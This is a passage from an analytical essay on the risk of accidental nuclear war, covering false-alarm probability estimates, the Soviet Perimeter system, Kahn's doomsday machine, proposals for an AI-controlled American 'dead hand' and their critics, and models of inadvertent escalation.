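Marsh defines launch under attack as requiring warnings from both kinds of sensor, so an accidental launch would require two overlapping false alarms. She allowed three minutes to carry out the launch order, which left 27 of the 30 minutes that a missile takes to arrive from the Soviet Union. The chance that a second false alarm follows within 27 minutes of the first is 27/525,600, or about 0.00005, which gives an expected wait of 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the expected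 wait is about 58,400 years. Marsh concluded that the United States would "probably never" launch by accident under this policy if false alarms became no more frequent.

She thought these waits were, if anything, too short, because she had counted any two false alarms, even from the same kind of sensor. But she also assumed that false alarms were independent, and her own data cast doubt on this. Two of the six conferences followed the test scenario of 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980. Both put false missile data into the system after the sensors, where a second kind of sensor offers no protection unless somebody checks the sensors themselves. If one false alarm in a hundred seemed to come from both kinds of sensor, the expected wait would fall from 19,467 years to about 100.

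Borning thought that designers of very complex systems could not be certain that "all the assumptions about independence are correct". He added that backup components complicate a system and so create new ways for it to fail. He also criticized a calculation that Richard Garwin made for his plan to launch missiles by a fixed procedure. Garwin calculated the chance that random electrical noise would match the secret code for firing the missiles. He found that even with 1,000 random signals a minute, the danger would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading" because it left out every other way the system could go wrong. For example, a false alarm from the infrared satellites could cause the leadership to send the correct code.

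### How does a small yearly risk add up?

A state that installs an automatic trigger will presumably leave it on for a long time. If the chance of an accidental launch is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A 1 percent yearly risk of a mistaken launch grows to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent, over 50 years. If a machine had a 10 percent chance each year of a false alarm that reached its launch threshold, it would be more than 99 percent likely to launch by mistake in that time. To keep the 50-year risk below 1 percent, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 5,000.

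Engineers could not confirm by observation that a trigger averaged no more than one false alarm in 5,000 years. They would need about 15,000 years without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident, because a system that averages one in 5,000 years has about a 5 percent chance of running that long without one. Running 1,000 copies for 15 years would not be an adequate substitute, because they would all be watching the same sky, and a single event such as a moonrise could cause false alarms in all of them.

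### What have researchers estimated?

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated the risk of a false alarm starting a war, using a mathematical model of the steps from an alarm to a launch. They argued that missiles with short flight times would leave almost no time for a decision unless a state launched on warning, and that both superpowers seemed to expect to do so in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data on false alarms, they concluded that a lengthy crisis would produce one severe enough to trigger an attack about 50 percent of the time.

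An alarm is dangerous in this kind of model if officers cannot explain it before they must decide. Suppose they take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm, and the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alarms are resolved quickly but a few take much longer. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is *e*^(−*w*/3.5). That is about 1 percent after 16 minutes but 40 percent after 3.25 minutes, so a shorter flight time can greatly increase the danger even if the sensors don't change.

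A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how a figure near 50 percent can arise. At the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would include about 21. If each had a 3 percent chance of remaining unresolved for too long, the chance of this happening at least once would be 1 − 0.97^21, or about 47 percent. The result depends heavily on what counts as an alarm. Marsh criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat, because NORAD staff resolved nearly all of these possible threats without calling a more serious conference.

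Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur, so their 50 percent is not a yearly risk. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated a yearly risk for the United States and Russia in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The model multiplies probabilities where several things must all go wrong, and adds rates where any one of several routes would be enough. One route, for example, requires a false alarm, a decision by officers to take it to the country's leader, and a decision by the leader to fire.

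The researchers gave most inputs a range instead of a single value. For the rate of false alarms, they used NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, because NORAD has released none since the mid-1980s, and they assumed that the Russian system behaves roughly like the American one. They put the yearly chance of a crisis between 0 and 6 percent, with the most likely value at 2 percent, or one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis every 50 years. They assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days and that, during it, an alarm on one kind of sensor alone could reach the leader if nobody resolved it in time. A computer then drew values from these ranges 10,000 times.

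The main version of the model assumed that leaders might believe a false alarm even in quiet times. The average yearly risk was 2 percent and the median 0.9 percent, with 90 percent of the results between 0.02 and 7 percent. A second version assumed that leaders would fire only during a crisis. The average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 percent. If the yearly risk stayed constant for 50 years, the total risk would be about 1 percent at the low end of the first range and 97 percent at the high end.

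Barrett and colleagues also compared their results with the absence of any such war in the 37 years after 1975, when they assume the present procedures began. Even if the yearly risk were 8 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of 37 years without a war. The absence of war is therefore strong evidence only against estimates above that level.

Other researchers have arrived at similar numbers. Hellman estimated that nuclear deterrence between the two countries fails at a rate of around 1 percent a year. His later *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* recommends the method engineers use for nuclear power plants, which breaks a catastrophe into a sequence of steps. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, applied Bayes' theorem to 66 years of history and found that the expected probability of a nuclear war in that period was more than 50 percent, which is equivalent to a constant risk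 of just over 1 percent a year.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequencies from Hellman, so the two estimates are not independent. Barrett and colleagues counted only launches in response to a mistaken warning, whereas Hellman and Lundgren also included wars that start in other ways, such as a conventional war that turns nuclear.

### Are the estimates only guesses?

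Critics can fairly object that the most important inputs are guesses. No leader has ever fired nuclear missiles because of a false alarm, so there are no data on how often one would. Barrett and colleagues instead use a standard formula for events that have never happened, which includes no knowledge of how presidents make decisions. If something has failed to occur in *n* opportunities, and every probability seemed equally likely at the start, its average estimated probability is 1/(*n* + 2). They found no case of a leader considering a launch over a false alarm during a crisis, so *n* is 0 and the average chance of firing is one half. For quiet times they count one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so *n* is 1 and the average chance is one third.

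The model uses the same formula to estimate the chance that a Threat Assessment Conference leads to a Missile Attack Conference, which had never happened in the United States. If there have been fewer Threat Assessment Conferences, there is less evidence that they usually end safely, so the estimated chance that the next one goes further rises. Better sensors make these conferences rarer, but they therefore reduce the model's estimate of the risk by less than one might expect.

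Counting past incidents has a similar weakness. Podvig (2025) argues that the danger of each Soviet or Russian accident or false alarm depends on the country's doctrine, operations and command system. Two alarms may look the same in a table even though officers could have dismissed one immediately and the other might have reached the country's leader.

The absence of nuclear war does not show how high the risk was. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that no proxy war drew the great powers into fighting each other during the Cold War because leaders managed a continuously high risk, sometimes barely. They may be right, but the record would look the same if the risk had been low. In their forecasts, they break the danger into factors and judge in words how likely each is to rise, without calculating an overall probability.

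The best reply to the objection is that some conclusions hold even if the guesses behind them are wrong. If leaders are half as likely to fire as Barrett and colleagues assume, the estimated risk falls by half, but a measure that prevents two thirds of the dangerous alarms still prevents two thirds of them. The researchers give more weight to such comparisons than to the exact yearly figures. In their main model, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have more time to find out that an alarm was false. The comparison could still be misleading if the model leaves out an important way for things to go wrong.

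An automatic trigger would fire every time an alarm reached its threshold, so its yearly risk is the rate of such alarms and doesn't depend on the guess about leaders. There are some data on that rate, since NORAD had six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years. A trigger with a false alarm rate 100 times lower would still have about a 35 percent chance of starting a war by mistake within 50 years. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a rate more than 4,000 times lower than NORAD's.

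## Has automatic retaliation been built, and what is the case for it?

The Soviet system Perimeter is the closest any state is known to have come to automatic retaliation. It was meant to launch a retaliatory strike after a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. In the United States, such ideas never got beyond proposals. The best-known argument against automatic retaliation is older than Perimeter and came from a strategist whose calm about nuclear war most people found indecent.

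### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* (excerpted in Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, 2014), he imagined a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would cost perhaps $10 billion and sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. The toy detector also launches at a count of five, but it counts bright points over the enemy's missile fields rather than explosions at home.

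According to the Hudson Institute, which he later founded, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first four. Coding errors aside, Kahn thought it looked like an ideal way to deter a Soviet attack. But he objected that if deterrence fails, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving leaders control of the trigger did not satisfy him either, because he doubted that any government would spend billions of dollars to let a few individuals decide whether the human race survived.

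Kahn also considered a computer that had detailed information about world affairs. The United States would publish a list of things the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviet Union would then hurry to build its own machine and publish its own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side from having such a machine. More information about the world would therefore not have made the device safer.

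Kahn worried more about what he called a Homicide Pact Machine, a milder alternative to the doomsday machine. If deterrence failed, each side would automatically destroy the other, but the rest of humanity might survive. Politicians found this less bizarre because the enemy's weapons, rather than their own, would kill them, and Kahn thought the idea was dangerous because it no longer seemed bizarre. Perimeter and the wired detector are much closer to the homicide pact than to the doomsday machine.

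### How Perimeter works

Soviet engineers devised Perimeter in the 1970s to keep a sudden strike on Moscow from paralysing the missile force. Bruce Blair (1993) based his account in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) later interviewed Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build it.

Perimeter is normally switched off. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, activates it by sending a message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that lower ranks need to launch missiles. Once the bunker has that part, it can issue a valid launch order without another message from Moscow.

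In Thompson's account, which also appears in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, the system then runs a series of tests. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors check whether a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet soil. If one seems to have exploded, the system checks its communication links to the General Staff. If the links still work and there are no further signs of attack for between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because somebody who can order a counterattack is presumably still alive. If the links have failed, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker, who may be quite junior.

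According to Blair, a buried antenna transmits the bunker's order to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets launch themselves and fly over the nuclear missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order by radio, and the missiles below fire without any action by their own crews. The order takes this route because an attack might have destroyed the cables and radio stations that normally carry orders.

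On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union tested a command rocket, which launches other missiles by sending them a signal. American intelligence saw two missiles take off 40 minutes apart and noticed nothing special about them. Blair later learned that the first was the command rocket, fired from the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia, and that its signal had launched the second, an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, towards a target area in Kamchatka.

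Until 1991, the United States also had command rockets. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System would have broadcast a recorded launch order to missile crews, who would still have had to carry it out. The Soviet rockets bypassed the crews, who were the last people who might have hesitated.

### Was it ever fully automatic?

Blair called Perimeter a "doomsday machine" and wrote that it was "totally automated" apart from a small team that carried out certain mechanical procedures. By his description, the team had no decision to make. Some American intelligence officials doubted the whole story when it appeared. The Roanoke Times (1993) quoted Robert Gates, the former head of the CIA, as saying his instinct was that the Soviets "wouldn't do that", though he had learned not to rule such things out.

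Yarynich disagreed with Blair about the team, telling Thompson that the officers in the bunker could decide not to launch. David Hoffman, who also drew on Yarynich for his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but chose one with a duty crew. Podvig likewise distinguishes the system the Soviet Union deployed from the fully automatic one it only considered. People now often use the name "Dead Hand" for both, which accounts for some of the confusion.

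Former Soviet officials have also contradicted one another. In interviews for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, General Varfolomei Korobushin described a system that would launch everything automatically when sensors detected light, radiation and blast. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that he had worked on such a design but that the General Staff had rejected it.

The version with a crew is better supported, because Yarynich had worked on the system himself and even Blair's account includes people in the bunker. But having a crew may matter less than it seems to, because whoever is on duty would be a soldier underground with a checklist and every sign that the enemy had just destroyed his country. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

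Russian officials have become less secretive about Perimeter. In 2011, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told a newspaper that it existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a general who held a senior post in the same forces in the 1990s, later said that it still worked and that engineers had improved it. He was complaining about its limits, since Russia could use it to launch only the missiles that survived an enemy's first strike. Peck, in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, nevertheless took his remarks as a sign that the system might be "deadlier than ever".

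On 31 July 2025, during an online exchange of insults, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, advised President Trump to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions", without saying whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin's spokesman played the matter down. Medvedev's remark shows that a senior Russian official was willing to use Perimeter as a public threat, but it is not evidence of how the system works today.

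### Explosions and predictions

A launch-on-warning trigger acts when sensors detect something that looks like a missile, which means a warhead will probably explode in 20 or 30 minutes, while Perimeter acts only after an explosion. Explosions are much easier to confirm than launches, because a nuclear blast shakes the ground, raises the air pressure and leaves radiation behind, and few other things do all three at once.

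The false alarms caused by the moonrise in 1960, sunlight in 1983 and a Norwegian rocket in 1995 would not have met Perimeter's conditions, because nothing exploded. But in June 1980 a faulty chip downstream of the sensors produced reports of missiles that had already hit their targets, and a similar fault could presumably create a false report of an explosion.

A system that waits for explosions can still be triggered by unmodelled events, meaning events that its designers left out and that produce the same signal as an attack. In February 2013, a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, a Russian city surrounded by military sites, with the energy of several hundred kilotons of TNT. It produced a flash brighter than the sun, a blast wave that broke thousands of windows, and a seismic signal. It left no nuclear radiation, so a system that required radiation would not have been triggered, but no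 public source describes how Perimeter combines its sensor data.

A real nuclear explosion might not be an attack either. Slate asked whether an accident or a terrorist bomb could set the system off. One explosion near the General Staff's headquarters could satisfy two of the tests, because it would trigger the sensors and also cut the lines to the bunker. The two tests are therefore not independent checks. Infrared and radar sensors have the same problem, since one rocket can set off both.

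An accidental launch would still require that someone had activated the system beforehand and that the crew cooperated. This makes it very unlikely on an ordinary day, but considerably more likely in a crisis, when the General Staff would have switched the system on. Blair thought the risk was impossible to know but clearly rose at such times. RAND treats a false indication of attack from the "Dead Hand" as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, alongside a false alarm from early warning and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

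Like the toy detector, Perimeter has no model of consequences. Its sensors can register that a city at home has been hit, but nothing in the system except the people in the bunker represents the cities its order would destroy.

### Garwin's 50 missiles

Under Richard Garwin's plan, a detected attack would launch about 50 Minuteman missiles by a fixed procedure. The missiles would take off unarmed and would arm themselves only if they received a coded command in flight. Garwin hoped that a launch on false evidence would never happen, but if it did, he wanted the warheads to be harmless and the United States to still have missiles left. He also discussed missiles that would take off armed but could be disarmed, and missiles that nobody could disarm.

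This is cleverer than an ordinary launch on warning, because the missiles leave on a prediction but can stay unarmed until something has exploded. Suppose the American missiles leave their silos 15 minutes after a Soviet launch. They escape the incoming warheads, which land at about 30 minutes, and stay in the air until about 45 minutes. In principle, the leadership could wait to see whether anything exploded before sending the command to arm.

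Borning pointed out that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming towards it and might retaliate. Radar cannot distinguish an unarmed warhead from an armed one, and a Soviet leader could hardly rely on an American assurance that the launch was only a precaution. Garwin's proposal would let the Americans call off their attack if they discovered after 20 minutes that the alarm had been false, but by then armed Soviet missiles could be on their way.

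### Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. A district court dismissed the case in July 1984. In the transcript of the appeal hearing, the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, makes two arguments. The first is that only Congress can declare war, and missiles fired on an electronic warning would start one before Congress could meet. The second is that the Constitution gives command of the forces to the President, who cannot hand his judgement over to a computer. Brisson said Congress could fix the first problem by approving the policy, but not the second.

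One of the judges stated the theory more sharply than she had. If no human being would be involved once the warning came, he suggested, then the decision to install the system was itself a decision to fight a nuclear war if a condition that nobody controlled was met. This accurately describes the wired detector, but the case ended before anyone could produce evidence on how well it described the American system.

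The government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the issue was whether courts should rule on launch on warning, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He argued that military affairs belong to Congress and the President, and that Congress approved any such capability by paying for it. He also warned that a missile from a submarine off Washington might arrive in three minutes, and that the Constitution could hardly forbid the country to prepare for that. A judge remarked that the technology to respond would be a powerful deterrent.

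The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985. The district judge had said the case raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the appeals court instead found no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions.

Johnson tried again in *Johnson v. Secretary of Defense*. This time he alleged that the Secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability, and that the President had too little time to make any decision, so presidential powers had unlawfully passed to subordinates. A challenge to launch on warning came before the Ninth Circuit again in 1988, and Judge Beezer wrote the opinion. No American court has declared the policy unconstitutional or established whether a president with a few minutes to choose is really making a decision.

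### An American "dead hand"

Johnson saw the shortage of time as a reason to give up launch on warning, but others have used it to argue for automating such launches. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons might soon leave the President too little time to act. They cited an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile could strike within six minutes of launch, and added that stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with almost no warning.

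Lowther and McGiffin considered three remedies before proposing a fourth. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for example by putting its land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack. Or it could place its own fast missiles near its enemies' borders, so that those enemies would feel the same pressure and agree to negotiate. They saw serious drawbacks in each. Under their fourth option, the President would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and an AI system would detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and order the launch.

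Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, saw eerie similarities between the proposal and the Soviet system, Perimeter, and the proposal's title invites the comparison. But Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their system would differ significantly from Perimeter because it would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. That makes it much closer to the wired detector. The American system would act while the President was alive but short of time, whereas Perimeter would act after an attack had left nobody in authority to ask.

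O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the time was not shrinking. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glider launched on a rocket would take longer to arrive than an ordinary intercontinental missile. Russia's new nuclear torpedo threatens ports but cannot reach the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which is in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles have threatened Washington for decades. O'Brien's argument is persuasive about surprise, since satellites would still see a glider's rocket take off, but less so about confirmation. A glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so it stays below a ground radar's horizon for longer. A system that waits for both infrared and radar detection would therefore have to wait longer for the radar.

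O'Brien also objected that the data would be unreliable. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, and he pointed out that Go players always know where the stones are. An enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it began. A machine that treated missing data as a sign of attack would be extremely dangerous. If it were designed to tolerate such losses, he asked, how would it solve the problem any better than the people it replaced?

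Lowther and McGiffin conceded that a system cannot learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as a program learns Go, and that the failures of AI are numerous. They also said their main concern was the shortage of time, whichever solution the country chose.

The military showed little enthusiasm. In September 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hold back from using AI. The government has since promised to keep a human in the loop. Neither position rules out AI elsewhere in the network. O'Brien wants AI to sort intelligence for analysts. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former State Department official Chris McGuire says AI belongs in early warning but "pressing the button must stay with the president".

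### Does automation make retaliation more certain?

The best argument for automatic retaliation is that it would deter an enemy who doubts that human leaders would fire back. Since firing back may save nobody, such an enemy might attack in the hope that the surviving leaders would lose their nerve, or that no leaders would survive. An automatic system would retaliate in either case, so an enemy who knew about it would not attack.

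A little algebra shows when this matters. Suppose that an enemy would gain *G* from an attack that went unanswered and lose *L* from one that brought retaliation, each compared with not attacking. If the enemy believes that the chance of retaliation is *q*, attacking looks worthwhile only if

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*, which is the same as *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss would be 99 times the gain, a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter. A state with submarines that nobody can find has probably convinced its enemies that *q* is far higher than that. Raising *q* from 90 percent to 100 would then add almost no deterrence, while the machine would still add its full risk of a mistaken launch. Automation could deter much more only for a state whose enemies think one quick strike might bring *q* close to zero.

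The formula also assumes that the enemy is choosing between attacking and peace. In a crisis, an enemy who expects an attack within the hour is choosing between striking first and being struck first, and may strike even if retaliation is certain. Making retaliation automatic would not deter that enemy, and fear of the automatic system might have helped cause the panic.

Because *q* is what the enemy believes, the machine has to be public. In the 1964 satire *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it, so it deters no one. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret until after the Cold War, so it cannot have deterred Americans who had never heard of it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that James Woolsey, another former head of the CIA, replied "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" when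 Thompson described the system to him.

### Does it take the pressure off?

The people who built Perimeter give a different reason for it that also makes sense of its secrecy. In a passage from Thompson's article, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Alexander Zheleznyakov, say the system was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who gets an uncertain warning is under pressure to fire before he is killed. If he can switch on Perimeter instead, he can wait, because retaliation will follow even if the warning is true and he dies.

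The most attractive argument for automation is that it can replace launch on warning. Like submarines that an enemy cannot find, an automatic system makes it less risky for leaders to hold fire, so they can demand stronger evidence of an attack before launching. But this argument supports only a system that waits until it detects nuclear explosions. A system that launches on warning, like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed, would itself create the risk of a hasty launch.

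It is also hard to know whether Perimeter ever had this effect. The evidence comes from men who worked on Soviet missiles and had reason to make the system look good, and there is no publicly known crisis in which a leader switched it on and waited. Yesin's complaint is another reason for doubt, because a leader who believes that a first strike will destroy most of his missiles has a reason to launch early even if Perimeter can fire the rest.

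### Who else could give the order?

Any state that relies on deterrence has to worry about a decapitating strike, which kills its leaders before they can order retaliation. Automating retaliation is one answer, but a state can also solve the problem by giving more people the authority to order it, so that someone with authority survives.

Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior American commanders had advance permission to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He called this arrangement the American version of the doomsday machine, and its conditions were nearly the same as those of the Soviet Perimeter system. British prime ministers write a sealed letter for each missile submarine, which its commander opens only if the government appears to have been destroyed. O'Brien suggested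 that the United States could copy the British letters, or restore in-flight refueling to the President's aircraft so that he could stay aloft longer.

These arrangements are also dangerous, because each additional person who can order a launch might do so wrongly. Blair wanted the United States to revoke its advance permissions and both countries to dismantle their "doomsday systems". Still, an officer with a sealed letter can listen for radio broadcasts, notice that the war is over, or refuse the order.

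The choice may be harder for Russia. According to the introduction to the ChinaTalk conversation, Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. Russia has traditionally kept more of its warheads on land, where an enemy can find the silos, and it has concentrated its command around Moscow. But it also has missile submarines and missiles on trucks, which are hard to destroy all at once. Perimeter's own rockets would be useless unless some of those missiles survived, and an officer with the right codes and a working radio could launch the surviving missiles too.

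## How could one false alarm draw two states into war?

Under Richard Garwin's plan to launch unarmed missiles, the other side could see the launch and might not be able to tell what it was for. Milder precautions have the same weakness. For example, a commander who fears an attack gets bombers ready to take off because they are easy to destroy on the ground, but a commander who is planning an attack also gets them ready.

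The danger that a false alarm could lead to war became a public worry after 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip made nonexistent missiles appear on American screens. Borning reports that commanders told about 100 B-52 crews to start their engines, put land-based missile crews on higher alert and notified the submarines. The Soviet Union may well have observed some of this. Pentagon officials said they had seen no discernible rise in Soviet readiness, but when reporters asked Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross whether the two sides' alerts could escalate, he answered, "I'm going to duck that question." At a later press conference, officials could not rule out that another false alarm would set off a chain reaction.

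The lack of a Soviet response is only mildly reassuring, because there is no public record of what Soviet officers saw. If they missed the alert, the incident does not show how they would have responded to one they noticed.

Strategists call this danger inadvertent escalation, meaning that a conflict grows through steps that neither side meant as moves towards war. Paul Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, traces it to tighter coupling within the forces. Coupling is how directly and quickly one part's output drives the next, and whether there is a chance to stop it. An ordinary army is loosely coupled, so it can lose a regiment and fight on. But a single submarine near the coast could destroy much of a bomber force or kill the national leadership, so nuclear commanders try to respond at once to every small threat. Each side also watches the other's forces, and Bracken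 concludes that the two arsenals have in some respects become a single system.

Bracken's main precedent is 1914, when the armies of Europe mobilized in response to one another. In his account nothing malfunctioned, and the alerts worked like ratchets, moving only towards war. Many historians would object to the example. Since the 1960s, Fritz Fischer and others have argued that German leaders knowingly risked a European war. If so, 1914 was much less of an accident than Bracken suggests.

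### Four reports in one night

Bracken's other example is the night of 5 November 1956. Britain and France were attacking Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary, and Moscow had just sent London and Paris a letter that hinted at rocket attacks. According to Bracken, four alarming reports then arrived together:

- Unidentified jets were flying over Turkey, and the Turkish air force had gone on alert.
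- A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters were over Syria.
- Somebody had shot down a British Canberra, a jet aircraft, also over Syria.
- A Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles, the strait between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean.

General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that these events might set off the NATO operations plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Bracken says the supposed jets were a flock of swans, the MiGs were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the Canberra had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise.

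Later research contradicts part of this. *Canberra Down!* (Nicolle, 2003), which draws on interviews with the pilot and the Egyptian officer who planned the interception, shows that Syrian fighters did shoot the Canberra down. The plane took off at 12.30 on 6 November, around dawn in Washington, so its loss cannot have been among the reports of the night before. *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026) also blames Syrian fighters, though it relies on a book that Nicolle co-wrote. Maloney adds that Turkey later denied receiving any Soviet request to send warships through the strait. His detailed study of nuclear forces in the crisis never mentions the swans.

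The four reports were therefore not all false, and they may not have arrived on the same night. Two of them, about the Canberra and the MiGs, were related because they came out of the same war. The Canberra case shows how one report can lend false support to another. Bracken notes that only Soviet MiGs could reach a high-flying Canberra, so the loss of one seemed to confirm that MiGs were there. But the crew had descended to about 10,000 feet to take photographs below the clouds, and at that height older, British-built Meteors could catch them. Most of Syria's own MiGs were still in crates.

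Bracken also argues that wider surveillance makes such coincidences more common, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose each of 20 listening posts has a 5 percent chance of sending an alarming report on any given night, independently of the others. Four or more such reports will arrive on about one night in 63. With 40 posts, this will happen about one night in seven. Staff who treat the coincidence itself as evidence will therefore be wrong far more often after the network doubles, even if each post is as accurate as before.

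### A model of two alerts

A small model shows when one side's alarm will fade and when it will grow. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let each side's alert level be a number, with 0 for an ordinary day, and suppose that each side sets its level to a fixed multiple of the other's last one:

- Soviet level = *s* × last American level
- American level = *a* × last Soviet level

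If a false alarm raises the American level to 10, the level after *n* full exchanges will be 10 × (*a* × *s*)^*n*. The alarm dies out if *a* × *s* is below one and grows if it is above one.

| Step | Calm: *s* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 | Crisis: *s* = 0.8, *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| American level after the false alarm | 10 | 10 |
| Soviet response | 5 | 8 |
| American response | 4 | 12 |
| Soviet response | 2 | 9.6 |
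| American response | 1.6 | 14.4 |

The product of the two multipliers is 0.4 in the calm case, so the alarm soon fades. It is 1.2 in the crisis, so the levels rise even though the Soviet side always responds with less than it sees. A cautious state can stop the growth by itself, but here it would have to keep its multiplier below 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

The time each exchange takes also matters. Ten exchanges in the crisis case would raise the American level from 10 to about 62. The leaders would have more than a week to telephone each other if each exchange took a day, but less than an hour if each took five minutes.

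A political crisis raises the multipliers because officers who already expect an attack are less ready to dismiss a warning as a computer error. Short warning times raise them because officers must respond before they can find out what the other side is doing. Forces vulnerable to a first strike also raise them, because commanders who wait will lose those forces if the warning is true. Going on alert may itself raise the multipliers because, as Bracken points out, it removes some of the checks that normally slow a response. A small shock might then die out, while one large enough to put both sides on high alert keeps growing.

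Better surveillance can raise or lower the risk that a false alarm leads to war. It lets a state see the other side's bombers moving, and a state may react to what it sees. But if it also shows that submarines are still in port and missiles are still in their silos, the state has a good reason to think that no attack is coming.

In the known cases, the alerts faded. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States put several bomber bases on higher alert and moved some of the aircraft elsewhere, partly to show the Soviets that it had seen the submarines. Bracken says that the Soviet Union apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. The model can represent this response only if *s* is negative, meaning that the Soviet side answers an alert by backing away.

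The 1956 crisis also ended with both sides standing down, though later than most histories suggest. According to Maloney, more than 20 Soviet bombers flew far into the Arctic on 19 and 20 November. American B-52s flew over the North Pole a few days later, and on 29 November the United States sent 72 B-47 bombers north. Some carried hydrogen bombs without the cores they needed to explode, but Soviet radar could not have detected that. The Soviet Union did not send a larger force in reply, and the Americans cancelled a planned flight of 180 bombers.

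Maloney reads these flights as signals and replies. The American reply involved more than three times as many aircraft as the Soviet flight, but the exchange ended because the Soviets barely responded to it. This reading is partly guesswork. The US Air Force began seeking permission on 8 November to send the 72 bombers across Canada, eleven days before the Soviet flight they supposedly answered, and Maloney found no document recording what President Eisenhower intended.

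### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument that accidents are inevitable in some systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by how tightly coupled they are and how complex their interactions are. He called a system complex if its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see at the time. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so people there usually have time to correct mistakes. Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster before anybody understands them.

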